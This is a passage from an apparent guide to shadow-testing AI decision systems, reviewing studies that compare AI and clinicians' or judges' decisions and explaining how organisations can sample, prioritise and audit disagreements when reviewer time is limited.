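The confirmed share can also vary widely within one hospital. Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, ran one company's software over about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans from an NHS trust in the English Midlands. One part of the software analysed the images, another analysed the radiologists' reports, and the system flagged any finding it detected in the image but not in the report. Two senior radiologists reviewed the flags, and a third settled any differences.

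| Condition | Flags | Confirmed misses | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Rib fracture | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Lung nodule | 109 | 10 | 9% |
| Clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism) | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Widened aorta | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| Emphysema | 63 | 29 | 46% |
| All | 330 | 63 | 19% |

Some of these differences have little to do with how well anyone reads a scan. Of the 109 nodule flags, 65 arose because the software misread the report. For example, the radiologist had described the nodule but called it a "lesion", so there was no disagreement. If none of those 65 was a real miss, excluding them raises the confirmed share for nodules from 9% to 23%. Most of the aorta measurements have no agreed international standard, so a confirmed "miss" may reflect where someone took the measurement. For collapsed lungs, 33 flags are too few to conclude much,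 since by the rule of three the true confirmed share could still be about 9%.

Bhatia and colleagues concluded that their radiologists missed far less than the 3% to 5% that other research had led them to expect. The study can't really support this, because the image software was set to catch only 50% to 65% of cases of each condition, to limit false alarms, and would probably have overlooked many of the findings that the radiologists overlooked. The company that supplied the software sponsored the study, and some of its staff were co-authors, though a low miss rate for radiologists would not obviously help sell the software.

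The reviewers did not know who the patient or the original radiologist was. This anonymity protects the radiologist's reputation, but it doesn't hide which answer was the AI's. A check like this flags a scan only when the AI detected something that the radiologist did not report, so a reviewer who knows how the cases were chosen also knows what each side decided. Organisers could fix this by mixing in scans that the AI had not flagged.

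### Lung clots, checked in both directions

An AI looked for clots on 32,501 lung scans at Northwell, a hospital network in New York, and its answer differed from the radiologist's on 708 (2.2%). Expert radiologists reviewed these disagreements, which included clots that only the AI reported and clots that only the radiologist reported. They found that the original radiologist was right in 545 cases and the AI in 163. Carey reported the results in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* after a radiology conference in December 2024. The published percentages imply roughly the following counts.

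| | Only the AI reported a clot | Only the radiologist reported a clot |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90 | 70 |
| Radiologist right | 155 | 390 |

If Northwell had used the Yale design, its reviewers would have read only the cases in the left-hand column. They would have found about 90 clots that the radiologists missed and 155 false alarms, and the AI might have looked useful, if slightly too quick to flag clots. They would not have seen the cases in the right-hand column, which include about 390 clots that the AI missed, more than 70% of its errors among the disagreements.

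The radiologists had seen the AI's answer, so the 708 disagreements don't include any clots that they first missed but reported after its warning. In a shadow run, the AI would probably have been right in a larger share of the disagreements. The reviewers did not check the cases where the AI and the radiologists agreed, so the number of clots that both missed is unknown.

### A second look at mammograms

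A German study of breast screening recorded radiologists' judgments both before and after they saw the AI's warning. The study, known as PRAIM (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*), followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and for 260,739 women at least one of them used software with an AI "safety net". Radiologists using it read the images first. If they saw nothing suspicious but the AI classified the images as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspect area, and they could change their reading or keep it.

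The AI's suspicion was high enough to trigger the safety net for 3,959 women (1.5%). The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, and radiologists changed their reading for 1,077. After discussion with colleagues, they called 541 women back for more tests, which found 204 cancers.

These alerts are unusually clear disagreements, but most remain unresolved. Tests found cancer in 204 women, confirming the AI's alerts, and no cancer in another 337. The remaining 1,692 women had no further tests as a result of the alert, either because the radiologist rejected it (1,156) or because nobody called the woman back after the discussion (536). Some of them may have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up. The AI was right in at least 9% of all alerts, and in 38% of those that led to tests.

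Even a confirmed cancer doesn't entirely settle who was right. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that sometimes never becomes dangerous, so for some of those women the radiologist's first reading may have done less harm than the correction.

The radiologists' first readings weren't fully independent of the AI either. The software also labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the list of waiting cases, so radiologists could tell from a missing label that the AI had not cleared the images. Radiologists still referred 8,032 of the women labelled normal for discussion with colleagues, and 20 of them turned out to have cancer. The label may have discouraged radiologists from looking harder at the other 147,000 or so, and the study has not yet shown how many cancers both they and the AI missed in that group.

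### Rib fractures and heart scans

*Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent comparison at an emergency department in Taipei, with the AI's output hidden from everyone treating the patients. The AI examined 23,251 X-rays from 20,908 visits over three months in 2023. In 1,357 visits, only the AI reported a broken rib, and in 148, only the radiologist did.

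The researchers followed up only 11 of these 1,505 disagreements. They chose cases in which the AI had reported a fracture, the patient had also had a CT scan, and the details seemed instructive. The CT scans confirmed a fracture in seven cases. The other four were false alarms caused by the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, a marker on a chest tube and image noise.

Doctors order CT scans for patients they are worried about, and the researchers then picked examples from among those. The 7 out of 11 therefore can't be applied to all 1,357 cases to estimate that radiologists missed more than 860 fractures. The 11 scans show only that the number of missed fractures was between 7 and 1,353. The true number matters a good deal for judging the AI. The radiologists reported fractures in 579 visits, and Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to half of rib fractures go unnoticed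 on X-rays in busy departments. If these radiologists missed fractures in another 579 visits, and the AI caught three-quarters of them, more than 430 of its apparent false alarms were correct.

The cases show how people miss fractures. Some patients had come in about something else, such as a blocked catheter, and others had only mild pain or a more obvious injury to the face or a limb. In one of the seven cases, the emergency physician had already found the fracture with an ultrasound scan, so the AI's finding differed from the radiologist's report but matched the treating doctor's.

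The other 2026 study, *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues), shows which patients the disagreements involved, but not who was right. It used data from 854 British patients who had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart before and during exertion that can reveal narrowed arteries. The clinicians received the AI's report along with the images, so this wasn't a silent comparison.

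Where both gave an answer, the clinician and the AI agreed on 512 patients (82%) and disagreed on 113. Most patients were healthy, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only about 0.30. Of the 151 patients whom at least one of them considered positive, they agreed on 38. The AI rejected another 222 scans because of poor image quality, although clinicians found only 10 of the 854 impossible to interpret.

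Disagreement was more common in patients with other illnesses.

| Condition | Disagreement with the condition | Disagreement without it |
|---|---|---|
| Known coronary artery disease | 28% | 16% |
| Diabetes | 26% | 16% |
| High blood pressure | 22% | 14% |

The AI saw only the images, while the clinicians also knew the patients' histories. Those histories could have helped the clinicians or misled them, since a doctor who knows that a patient has heart disease may be quicker to see signs of it on an unclear scan. The AI and the clinicians were also assessing different things. The AI estimated whether an artery had narrowed by at least 70%, and the clinicians recorded whether part of the heart moved abnormally under stress. If a patient had moderate narrowing, the clinician could say yes and the AI no, and both could be right. Nobody adjudicated the 113 disagreements, so we can't tell these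 explanations apart.

### Do people know something the AI does not?

Doctors often explain such differences by saying that they know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 heart specialists, who mostly gave this kind of explanation. Reviewers should be slow to side with the AI over the doctor if the explanation is usually true, but if it isn't, doctors can use it to excuse almost any error.

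The urgent-care study allows a rough check, because the adjudicators wrote down why one decision was better than the other. The physician's decision was better in 40 of the 111 serious disagreements. Information that the AI lacked explains about 12 of these. In about seven, the patient told the physician something that they had not told the AI, or contradicted their earlier answers. In about five, the physician saw something on the video, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. Many of the others were a matter of judgement, such as not sending a healthy young person with COVID-19 to an emergency department. In some, the AI had the information and overlooked it, as when it missed a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed and struggled to breathe at night.

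Evidence from cancer boards, the groups of specialists who plan treatment together, better supports the doctors' explanation. In the review by Liu and colleagues, AI systems and boards agreed in 62% to 76% of cases. In one of the reviewed studies, which covered 179 people with colon cancer, the AI tended to recommend more treatment than the board, and the two agreed less often about patients who were over 70 or frail. Some of the boards' reasons for overruling the AI, such as other illnesses or a patient's wishes, were missing from its input.

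But missing information doesn't explain every disagreement between boards and AIs. *Discrepancies Between MDT Recommendations and AI-Generated Decisions in Gynecologic Oncology* (Pergialiotis, Thomakos and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 599 patients and found that they disagreed most often about the stage of the cancer, meaning how far it had spread, which doesn't depend on the patient's wishes. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a 2026 study of liver and pancreatic cancers, suggests that some differences may come from local treatment habits, which can explain a board's choice without showing that it was a good one.

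In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, a 2026 study of 30 cases, the AI was more likely to depart from the official guidelines when the tumour board had also departed from them. The AI can't have been acting on what only the board knew, so something in those patients' files probably made the guidelines hard for both to apply.

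Boards still seem to do better when reviewers don't know whose advice they are reading. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, two blinded raters judged advice on 242 gynaecological cancers and gave the top score to 71.4% of the boards' recommendations and 56.8% of ChatGPT-5's. But when the researchers repeated the questions, the AI's advice changed in a clinically important way in 152 of the 242 cases. Whether its advice differed from the board's could therefore depend on which answer someone recorded.

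Tumor boards can also overlook things. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, the board made its decision on each of 17 patients before seeing advice from two small models. Each model proposed a different first treatment from the board's for at least ten patients. The board changed its plan for one patient, after a model flagged an examination that nobody had done yet. The board was reviewing its own decisions, so it may have judged them too leniently.

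### Judges who overruled an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether people who depart from an AI's advice get better results, which none of the studies above did. It examined bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city. A points-based algorithm estimated each defendant's risk from facts such as age and past arrests, then recommended release or detention. The judges saw the recommendation and could overrule it for any reason. They overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

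The judges' legal task was to release most people while limiting "misconduct", meaning missed court dates and new arrests. Comparing only their misconduct rates would be unfair, because a judge who detains more people will usually have fewer released defendants who commit misconduct, even without being better at predicting it. So for each judge, the researchers asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those it rated safest.

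This is hard to answer because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released many defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, and the records of those defendants show how such people tend to behave after release. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if everyone below a given risk score had been released. Their estimate depends on that extrapolation being sound, though several other methods gave similar results.

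On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Both groups worked from the same kind of report, which contained facts the algorithm ignored, but this extra information made some judges more accurate and others less accurate.

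This result may not apply to hospitals. The judges usually decided from the report, before seeing the defendant, while a doctor can examine a patient and ask questions. Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from medicine. One study found that when doctors departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, most of those decisions had no measurable justification. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

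Organisers of a shadow run can test the doctors' explanation on their own cases by marking each disagreement in which the doctor relied on a fact missing from the AI's input, confirming the fact, and checking whether reviewers sided with the doctor more often in those cases than in the rest. A doctor's belief that the extra fact mattered isn't enough evidence, since the weaker judges presumably believed the same.

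### Who proved right

The table lists the studies that compared an AI with clinicians case by case. "AI-only findings" means reviewers looked only at cases where the AI reported a problem and the clinician did not.

| Study | Direction | Could the human see the AI's answer? | Disagreements reviewed | AI right | Human right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care (Zeltzer and colleagues) | Both | Yes | 199 of 199 | 71 | 40 (88 similar) |
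| Brain bleeds, Yale (Rao and colleagues) | AI-only findings | No | 28 of 28 | 16 | 12 |
| Brain bleeds, Melbourne (Zia and colleagues) | AI-only findings | No | 20 of 20 | 9 | 10 (1 unclear) |
| Six chest conditions (Bhatia and colleagues) | AI-only findings | No | 330 of 330 | 63 | 267 |
| Lung clots (Carey) | Both | Yes | 708 of 708 | 163 | 545 |
| Mammogram alerts (Eisemann and colleagues) | AI-only findings | After a first reading | 541 of 2,233 | 204 | 337 |
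| Rib fractures (Huang and colleagues) | AI-only findings | No | 11 of 1,505 | 7 | 4 |
| Heart scans (Mahdavi and colleagues) | Both | Yes | 0 of 113 | Unknown | Unknown |

Across the brain, chest, lung-clot and rib studies, the AI was right in 258 of 1,097 reviewed disagreements, or 24%. That average mostly describes one AI looking for clots in one hospital network, because 708 of the cases come from Northwell. If Northwell had ended its study after a month, the average would be quite different, even with the same AIs and radiologists.

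The verdicts also mean different things in different rows. The AI was "right" in the Yale study if it found a bleed, in the urgent-care study if its plan followed the guidelines more closely, and in the mammogram study if tests found a cancer. The 267 cases in which the NHS radiologists were "right" include the nodules they had reported but the software had failed to recognise in their reports. Where the human could see the AI's answer, they had probably resolved many of the easiest disagreements before anyone counted them.

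The most serious problem for someone overseeing an AI is that the rows labelled "AI-only findings" leave out the AI's misses, which made up most of its errors at Northwell. Rates of human error are also hard to average, because reviewers confirmed a human error in 57% of the disagreements at Yale but in only 2 of 546 in the Boston study of lung nodules, where the radiologists could see the AI's output as they wrote. To learn what its own disagreements will contain, a hospital has to review some of them for each condition, including both findings that only the AI reported and findings that only the human reported.

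## Keeping the number of reviews manageable

Reviewing every disagreement, in both directions and for each condition, can easily take more hours than a hospital has. The review load is the number of cases reviewed multiplied by the time each one takes. Organisers also need to know how many reviews it takes to confirm one error, which is one divided by the share of disagreements confirmed as errors. If a fifth of the disagreements contain the kind of error they want to find, reviewers read five cases on average to find one.

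The number of cases reviewers read for each error they find depends on which errors they are looking for. In the earlier run of 10,000 cases with 1,611 disagreements, reviewers looking only for the 190 AI errors would read about 8.5 cases per error. If they also wanted to find the doctors' 490 errors, they would read about 2.4 cases per error.

### Two hospital checks with very different yields

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software over 25,104 chest X-rays that radiologists at two Dutch hospitals had already reported. The software flagged 5,289 of them (21%) because it detected a finding in the image but not in the report. A radiologist who worked for the software company reviewed all the flagged cases and found 47 clinically relevant misses, about one per 113 reviews. The hospitals' radiologists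 then rejected 12 of the 47, mostly because the finding was not clearly there. That left 35, about one per 151 reviews.

The company's radiologist spent about three seconds on each case and finished in under five hours, which is roughly eight minutes of reviewing per confirmed miss. The adjudicators in the urgent-care study needed 20 minutes a case. At that rate, reviewing the same flags would have taken more than 1,700 hours.

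The reviewer could work so fast because most flags were obviously harmless. Often the AI had detected something that wasn't there or didn't matter. Sometimes the radiologist had included the finding in a general phrase such as "known extensive disease", which the software could not match to anything specific. In a random sample of 529 flagged reports, 94 (18%) contained such wording.

The check could also have overlooked real misses. The software looked for only a few kinds of finding, such as nodules and collapsed lungs. If a radiologist described a nodule but wrongly called it harmless, the software raised no flag, because the report matched the image. The reviewer couldn't see patients' earlier scans. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 flags that the reviewer dismissed, so the study doesn't show how many of them were real misses.

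*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a much narrower check on 111,674 urgent CT scans, in which an AI looked for bleeding inside the skull, neck fractures and lung clots. The system alerted a quality team only if the AI gave a high probability of a problem, the radiologist's report was negative, and nobody had opened the AI's output. Only 46 scans met all three conditions, and 26 of them (57%) were missed diagnoses. Staff corrected the report within 24 hours for 85% of those 26.

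| | Chest X-rays (Topff and colleagues) | Urgent CT scans (*Cross-Check QA*) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans checked | 25,104 | 111,674 |
| Flags | 5,289 | 46 |
| Confirmed misses | 35 | 26 |
| Reviews per confirmed miss | 151 | 1.8 |
| Confirmed misses per 10,000 scans | 14 | 2.3 |

Each of the three conditions reduced the number of reviews by excluding scans that might have contained mistakes. Requiring a high probability kept the 12,412 scans that the AI considered positive and excluded the other 89%, including all those with a problem that the AI had missed. Requiring a negative report excluded the many scans on which the AI and the radiologist both reported a problem, including any where both were mistaken. Requiring that the radiologist had not opened the AI's output excluded cases in which the radiologist had seen the AI's warning and rejected it. Radiologists were probably right to reject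 many of those warnings, but a wrong rejection is also a missed diagnosis. This last condition would not reduce the number of reviews in a shadow run, because nobody treating the patients opens the AI's output.

The figures of 151 and 1.8 don't show that one hospital had the better method. The Dutch check covered less urgent findings on a kind of image that is harder to read, and it counted a miss only if it could have affected the patient. The narrower check found far fewer misses per scan, perhaps because its radiologists missed less or because its conditions excluded more misses. A check can reach a low number of reviews per error by discarding every doubtful case. Both checks looked only at findings that the AI reported and the radiologist did not, so neither could reveal what the AI missed.

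A fairer test of a filter is to compare it with reading cases at random. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports that an AI judge of AI-generated video advertisements flagged 91% of the scenes in which human reviewers thought the product looked wrong. But it flagged 70% of all scenes, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about 70% of the bad ones. A filter for missed liver lesions at Duke University did much better by this standard. Reviewers read 136 flagged scans and confirmed 13 misses, or about ten reviews per miss, according to Ridley's *AI speeds up peer review by flagging potential missed reads*. The researchers estimated that without AI they would have needed at least 66 reviews per miss.

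### When the hours run out

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, expresses the staffing problem as a coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = reviewer time available ÷ (number of cases to review × time per case)

If the ratio is below one, reviewers must leave some cases unread or read each one less thoroughly. Suppose a hospital group runs an AI silently on 1,000 cases a day, with the same mix of errors and acceptable variation as before. Two reviewers each have four hours a day, and each review takes five minutes. The last column assumes that a list of equivalent treatments has removed the acceptable variation.

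| | All disagreements | Without acceptable variation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements a day | 161 | 68 |
| Hours needed | 13.4 | 5.7 |
| Hours available | 8 | 8 |
| Coverage ratio | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| Backlog after 20 working days | 1,300 cases | None |

If all the disagreements are sent for review, the reviewers get through 96 a day and the backlog grows by 65 a day. After 20 working days, a new disagreement at the back of the queue waits more than 13 working days for a review. That delay may be tolerable if the organisers only want to know the AI's error rate, but not if one of the waiting cases is a patient whose doctor missed a clot.

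With one reviewer per case, the shorter list leaves more than two hours a day, enough to read 28 cases from the agreement sample. If two people judge each disagreement separately, even the shorter list takes more than 11 hours, not counting the time a third person spends settling their differences.

Reviewers could clear all 161 disagreements in eight hours by spending three minutes on each, but rushed reviewers tend to approve more. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get less time for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

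A less risky way to save time is to show reviewers where the problem is. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for American food benefits. The AI points to a particular discrepancy, such as a data-entry error, and supplies the information needed to check it, so an official doesn't have to search the whole file. The simulation assumes the expected saving, and also assumes that a review corrects a real error 80% of the time. The Dutch radiologist's three-second reviews also relied on a coloured overlay that marked the suspicious area. But a reviewer who starts from the AI's flag is no longer judging blind. Organisers can use pointers to sort the cases and keep the slower blind review for those that will count towards an error rate.

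### Five ways to review fewer cases

If there still isn't enough time to read every disagreement, organisers have to choose which ones to read. Their choice also determines whether they can estimate how often the AI is wrong.

| Method | What it can miss | Can organisers still estimate an error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity first | Errors in cases that look minor | Only for groups that reviewers read in full or sample at random |
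| AI confidence | Errors the AI is sure about | Only with a random sample of the remaining cases |
| Grouping by cause | An unusual error in a familiar-looking group | Yes, with a random sample from every group |
| Quick first look | Errors that the first reviewer dismisses | Yes, with a careful review of randomly chosen dismissals |
| Random sampling with known probabilities | A rare error outside the sample | Yes |

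One way to limit the number of reviews is to prioritize disagreements by severity. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a large English trial in which reviewers did this with 28,261 disagreements between an AI and the radiology reports. They read every potentially serious disagreement. For less serious ones, such as an enlarged heart, they stopped at 1,000 cases or read 20%. This spared them only 1,756 reviews, because so many of the disagreements were potentially serious.

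The reviewers read 26,505 cases and found something to act on in 4,994 and nothing in the other 21,511 (81%). The paper's summary gives 6,750 actionable cases, which is exactly 4,994 plus the 1,756 that nobody reviewed, so it appears to count every unread disagreement as a confirmed one. Organisers should report unread cases separately, because they can't be counted as either errors or clean cases.

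Reviewing only the most severe cases can also make the AI look better than it is. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent that sorts home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight into four levels of urgency. The agent chose a higher level than most of the clinicians in 105 cases and a lower one in 38. Two physicians reviewed the 17 cases in which it was at least two levels higher, and in the end they judged none a clear overreaction. But the physicians had read the agent's reasoning, and in six of the 17 they chose a lower level than the agent had.

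Nobody adjudicated the other 88 cases in which the agent was more cautious, or the 38 in which it was less cautious. The 38 are more worrying because a mistake there could leave a sick patient waiting. The published totals imply that two of them also differed by at least two levels, so a rule based on the size of a disagreement should apply whether the agent is more or less cautious.

**AI confidence.** *Cross-Check QA* kept the disagreements in which the AI was sure, which is a sensible way to look for human errors. For finding AI errors, it would be more natural to review the disagreements in which the AI was unsure, but this could miss its confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways to find such mistakes in several small language models' answers to financial questions. When people could check only 20% of the answers, methods based on the models' visible output caught 7%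 to 25% of the confident mistakes, compared with about 20% for random checking. Methods that examined the models' internal activity caught 26% to 40%, but they require access to the inside of the model.

Many disagreements have the same cause, so reviewers can save time by grouping them. In the Boston study of lung nodules, for example, Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues sorted the disagreements by type and found that nodule size was part of the mismatch in 166 of the 206 minor ones. If the tool consistently measured nodules as larger than the radiologists did, a reviewer could establish this from a few dozen scans without reading all 166.

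The developers of the agent for home readings had two language models sort all 105 of its more cautious decisions into recurring clinical patterns. One of these models had also made the decisions, so it may have shared the agent's view of what mattered. Reviewers should read a random sample of cases from every group, whoever does the sorting, because a group labelled "measurement difference" may include a few cases that don't fit the label.

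**A quick first look** can reduce the number of cases that need full review. In the Dutch check, one radiologist reduced 5,289 flags to 47, and the hospitals' radiologists examined only those. A language model can also take the first look. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) proposes using one to score answers to legal questions. Answers with a perfect score for correctness and a high score for relevance would skip expert review, and lawyers would read the rest.

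**Random sampling with known probabilities.** Reviewers can read some groups more heavily than others and still estimate the total, provided every case had a known chance of selection above zero. Each error they find then counts as one divided by that chance. Suppose 160 of the 1,611 disagreements could be serious. Reviewers read all 160 and a random fifth of the other 1,451, which makes 450 reviews. They find 30 AI errors among the serious cases and 32 in the sample:

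estimated AI errors among the disagreements = 30 + (32 × 5) = 190

They have done 28% of the reading, but the estimate is less precise. If the true number is 190, most samples of this kind would give an estimate between about 143 and 237. A cap, such as reviewing only the first 1,000 cases, doesn't work in the same way because early cases may differ from later ones. Hand-picked examples, such as the 11 X-rays that Huang and colleagues chose from 1,505 disagreements about broken ribs, don't work in the same way either.

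The methods work best in combination. Organisers can group the disagreements, read the serious groups in full and sample the rest at random.

### Review rates and reliability

An organisation also has to decide how much human review the AI will need once it acts on its own. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to calculate this, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). The AI completes each case and gives its confidence in the answer. The organisation accepts answers above a chosen level of confidence and sends the others to a person. The calculation is then:

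review rate = 1 − share accepted

reliability = (share accepted × success rate of accepted cases) + (review rate × success rate of reviewed cases)

cost per case = cost of running the AI + (review rate × cost of a review)

The organisation sets a target for reliability and picks the confidence threshold that meets it with the fewest reviews. It chooses the threshold using one set of cases and checks it on another, because a threshold can meet the target on the first set by luck. The system passes only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range, not just its average, is above the target.

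The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a CT scan. On the cases used to set the threshold, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. With a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated when it was wrong. The formula implies that about 84% of the Sonnet 5 answers the organisation would accept without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

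If a system's confidence hardly varies, the organisation can't easily use it to decide which cases people should review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it could meet the target only if people reviewed every case.

No human reviewed any cases in this test. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that a person would resolve 90% of the cases they received, so no threshold could achieve a reliability above 90%. This assumption matters more for a system that needs more review. If people resolved only 70%, the estimate for Sonnet 5 would fall from 85.6% to 79.7%, still above the target, but the estimate for GPT-5.4 would fall from 82.8% to 75.0%, below the target. A shadow run with an agreement sample can replace such assumptions with measured rates for both accepted and reviewed answers.

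### Which human judgements are worth buying

So far the choice has been between whole cases. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, consider which parts of a case a person should judge, after an AI has assessed all of them. In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about one part is:

value = (effect on the final decision)² × (variation in human judgement that the AI's assessment cannot predict)

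The second term differs from the size of the disagreement. Suppose an AI always proposes seven days of an antibiotic where the doctors choose five. They disagree every time, but anyone who knows this pattern can predict the doctors' choice perfectly, so asking another doctor adds nothing. If the AI calls every patient's allergy risk "moderate" while doctors' assessments range from none to severe, a person's judgement adds a lot.

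The researchers tried the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using ten aspects of each paper to predict its average review score. Human judgements on three aspects, together with the AI's assessments of all ten, predicted the score about as well as human judgements on all ten. When human judgements were limited to two aspects per paper, choosing the aspects where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree gave clearly worse predictions than using the rule to choose them.

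The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper (evidence, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have done just as well. The "human judgements" were summaries that a language model extracted from the written reviews, which probably made the results look better than they would with real reviewers.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for whole cases. It compared ways of choosing which cases to review under a fixed budget. One was to rank cases by how much a human's answer was likely to improve the final decision. When human input could change the decision in many cases, this worked better than ranking them by how narrowly the AI preferred its chosen action. It had no consistent advantage in a comparison designed to contain few such cases.

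Both methods aim to improve decisions rather than to find out how an AI fails. The rule Tan and colleagues tested never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and the human judgements therefore barely varied. The rule would probably miss a rare fatal overdose for the same reason. The researchers recommend that people always judge certain protected subjects, such as safety, and fully review a random sample of cases.

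### When most flags are harmless

A large number of harmless flags can also make reviewers worse at judging the rest. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

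Specialists are prone to this too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a Boston screening service over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw during that time showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists did the first readings during ordinary work and the later session was plainly an experiment.

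In the Dutch X-ray check, 0.9% of the flags led to a relevant finding. If the reviewer missed 30% of the real findings, there were about 67 rather than 47. This is only an illustration, since the software had marked where to look. Still, a filter like the one in *Cross-Check QA*, where more than half of the flags were real, may make reviewers more accurate as well as save them time.

The English trial showed signs of the same problem. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 57 patients whose flagged X-rays the reviewers had dismissed, though some of those cancers may not have been visible on the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues also warn of a "cry wolf" effect, in which radiologists who see too many false alarms stop trusting the AI.

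Airports deal with rare threats by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. Organisers of a shadow run could mix some known errors into the reviewers' cases in the same way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students who searched for a letter among similar ones. Extra trials that contained a target helped the students find more of the rare targets in the other trials, but mainly targets that resembled the added ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better at catching cancers than having two people screen.

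Even if the known errors don't sharpen anyone's attention, they show how many errors the reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted overdoses, they are probably missing some real ones too. Organisers should plant several kinds of error, since a reviewer who is alert to overdoses may still overlook an allergy. They should also leave the planted cases out when they calculate the AI's error rate.

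## Shadow runs of AI agents that take many steps

Most of the systems described so far gave one answer per case, such as a diagnosis or a dose. An agent is an AI system that works through a case in steps. A language model chooses each step, such as searching a database or sending an email, and the result affects what the agent does next. Organisers of a shadow run have to decide whether to compare the agent's steps or its results with those of people, and how to let it use tools without real effects.

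Suppose a customer reports that an $80 kettle arrived cracked. An employee opens the order, reads the refund policy and asks for a photo. When the photo arrives, the employee checks for earlier credits and finds that a colleague has already given the customer $20 for the damage. The employee refunds the other $60 and emails the customer.

### One step at a time, or the whole case

In one design, the organisers ask the agent for its next step at every point the employee reached. The agent sees everything the employee had seen and done so far and proposes one step, which the organisers log but don't carry out. They then show the agent what the employee did next and ask again.

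| Point the employee had reached | Employee's next step | Agent's proposed next step |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint received | Open the order | Open the order |
| Order open | Read the refund policy | Read the refund policy |
| Policy read | Ask for a photo | Ask for a photo |
| Photo received | Check for earlier credits | Refund $80 |
| $20 credit found | Refund $60 | Refund $60 |
| Refund paid | Email the customer | Email the customer |

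The agent matched the employee on five of six steps and proposed the right refund. But it proposed $60 only because the employee had found the earlier credit. Working alone, it would have paid $80 as soon as the photo arrived. It might have noticed the credit later, while writing the email, or not at all. We can't tell from the log, because each step of the comparison starts from what the employee actually did, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes.

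The employee's path also gives the agent hints. An agent that sees the employee looking for earlier credits has good reason to suspect there are some. Lopez and colleagues found a similar effect in language models that had read a clinician's reasoning. But every reply in this design is real, and the agent and the employee have the same information at each step.

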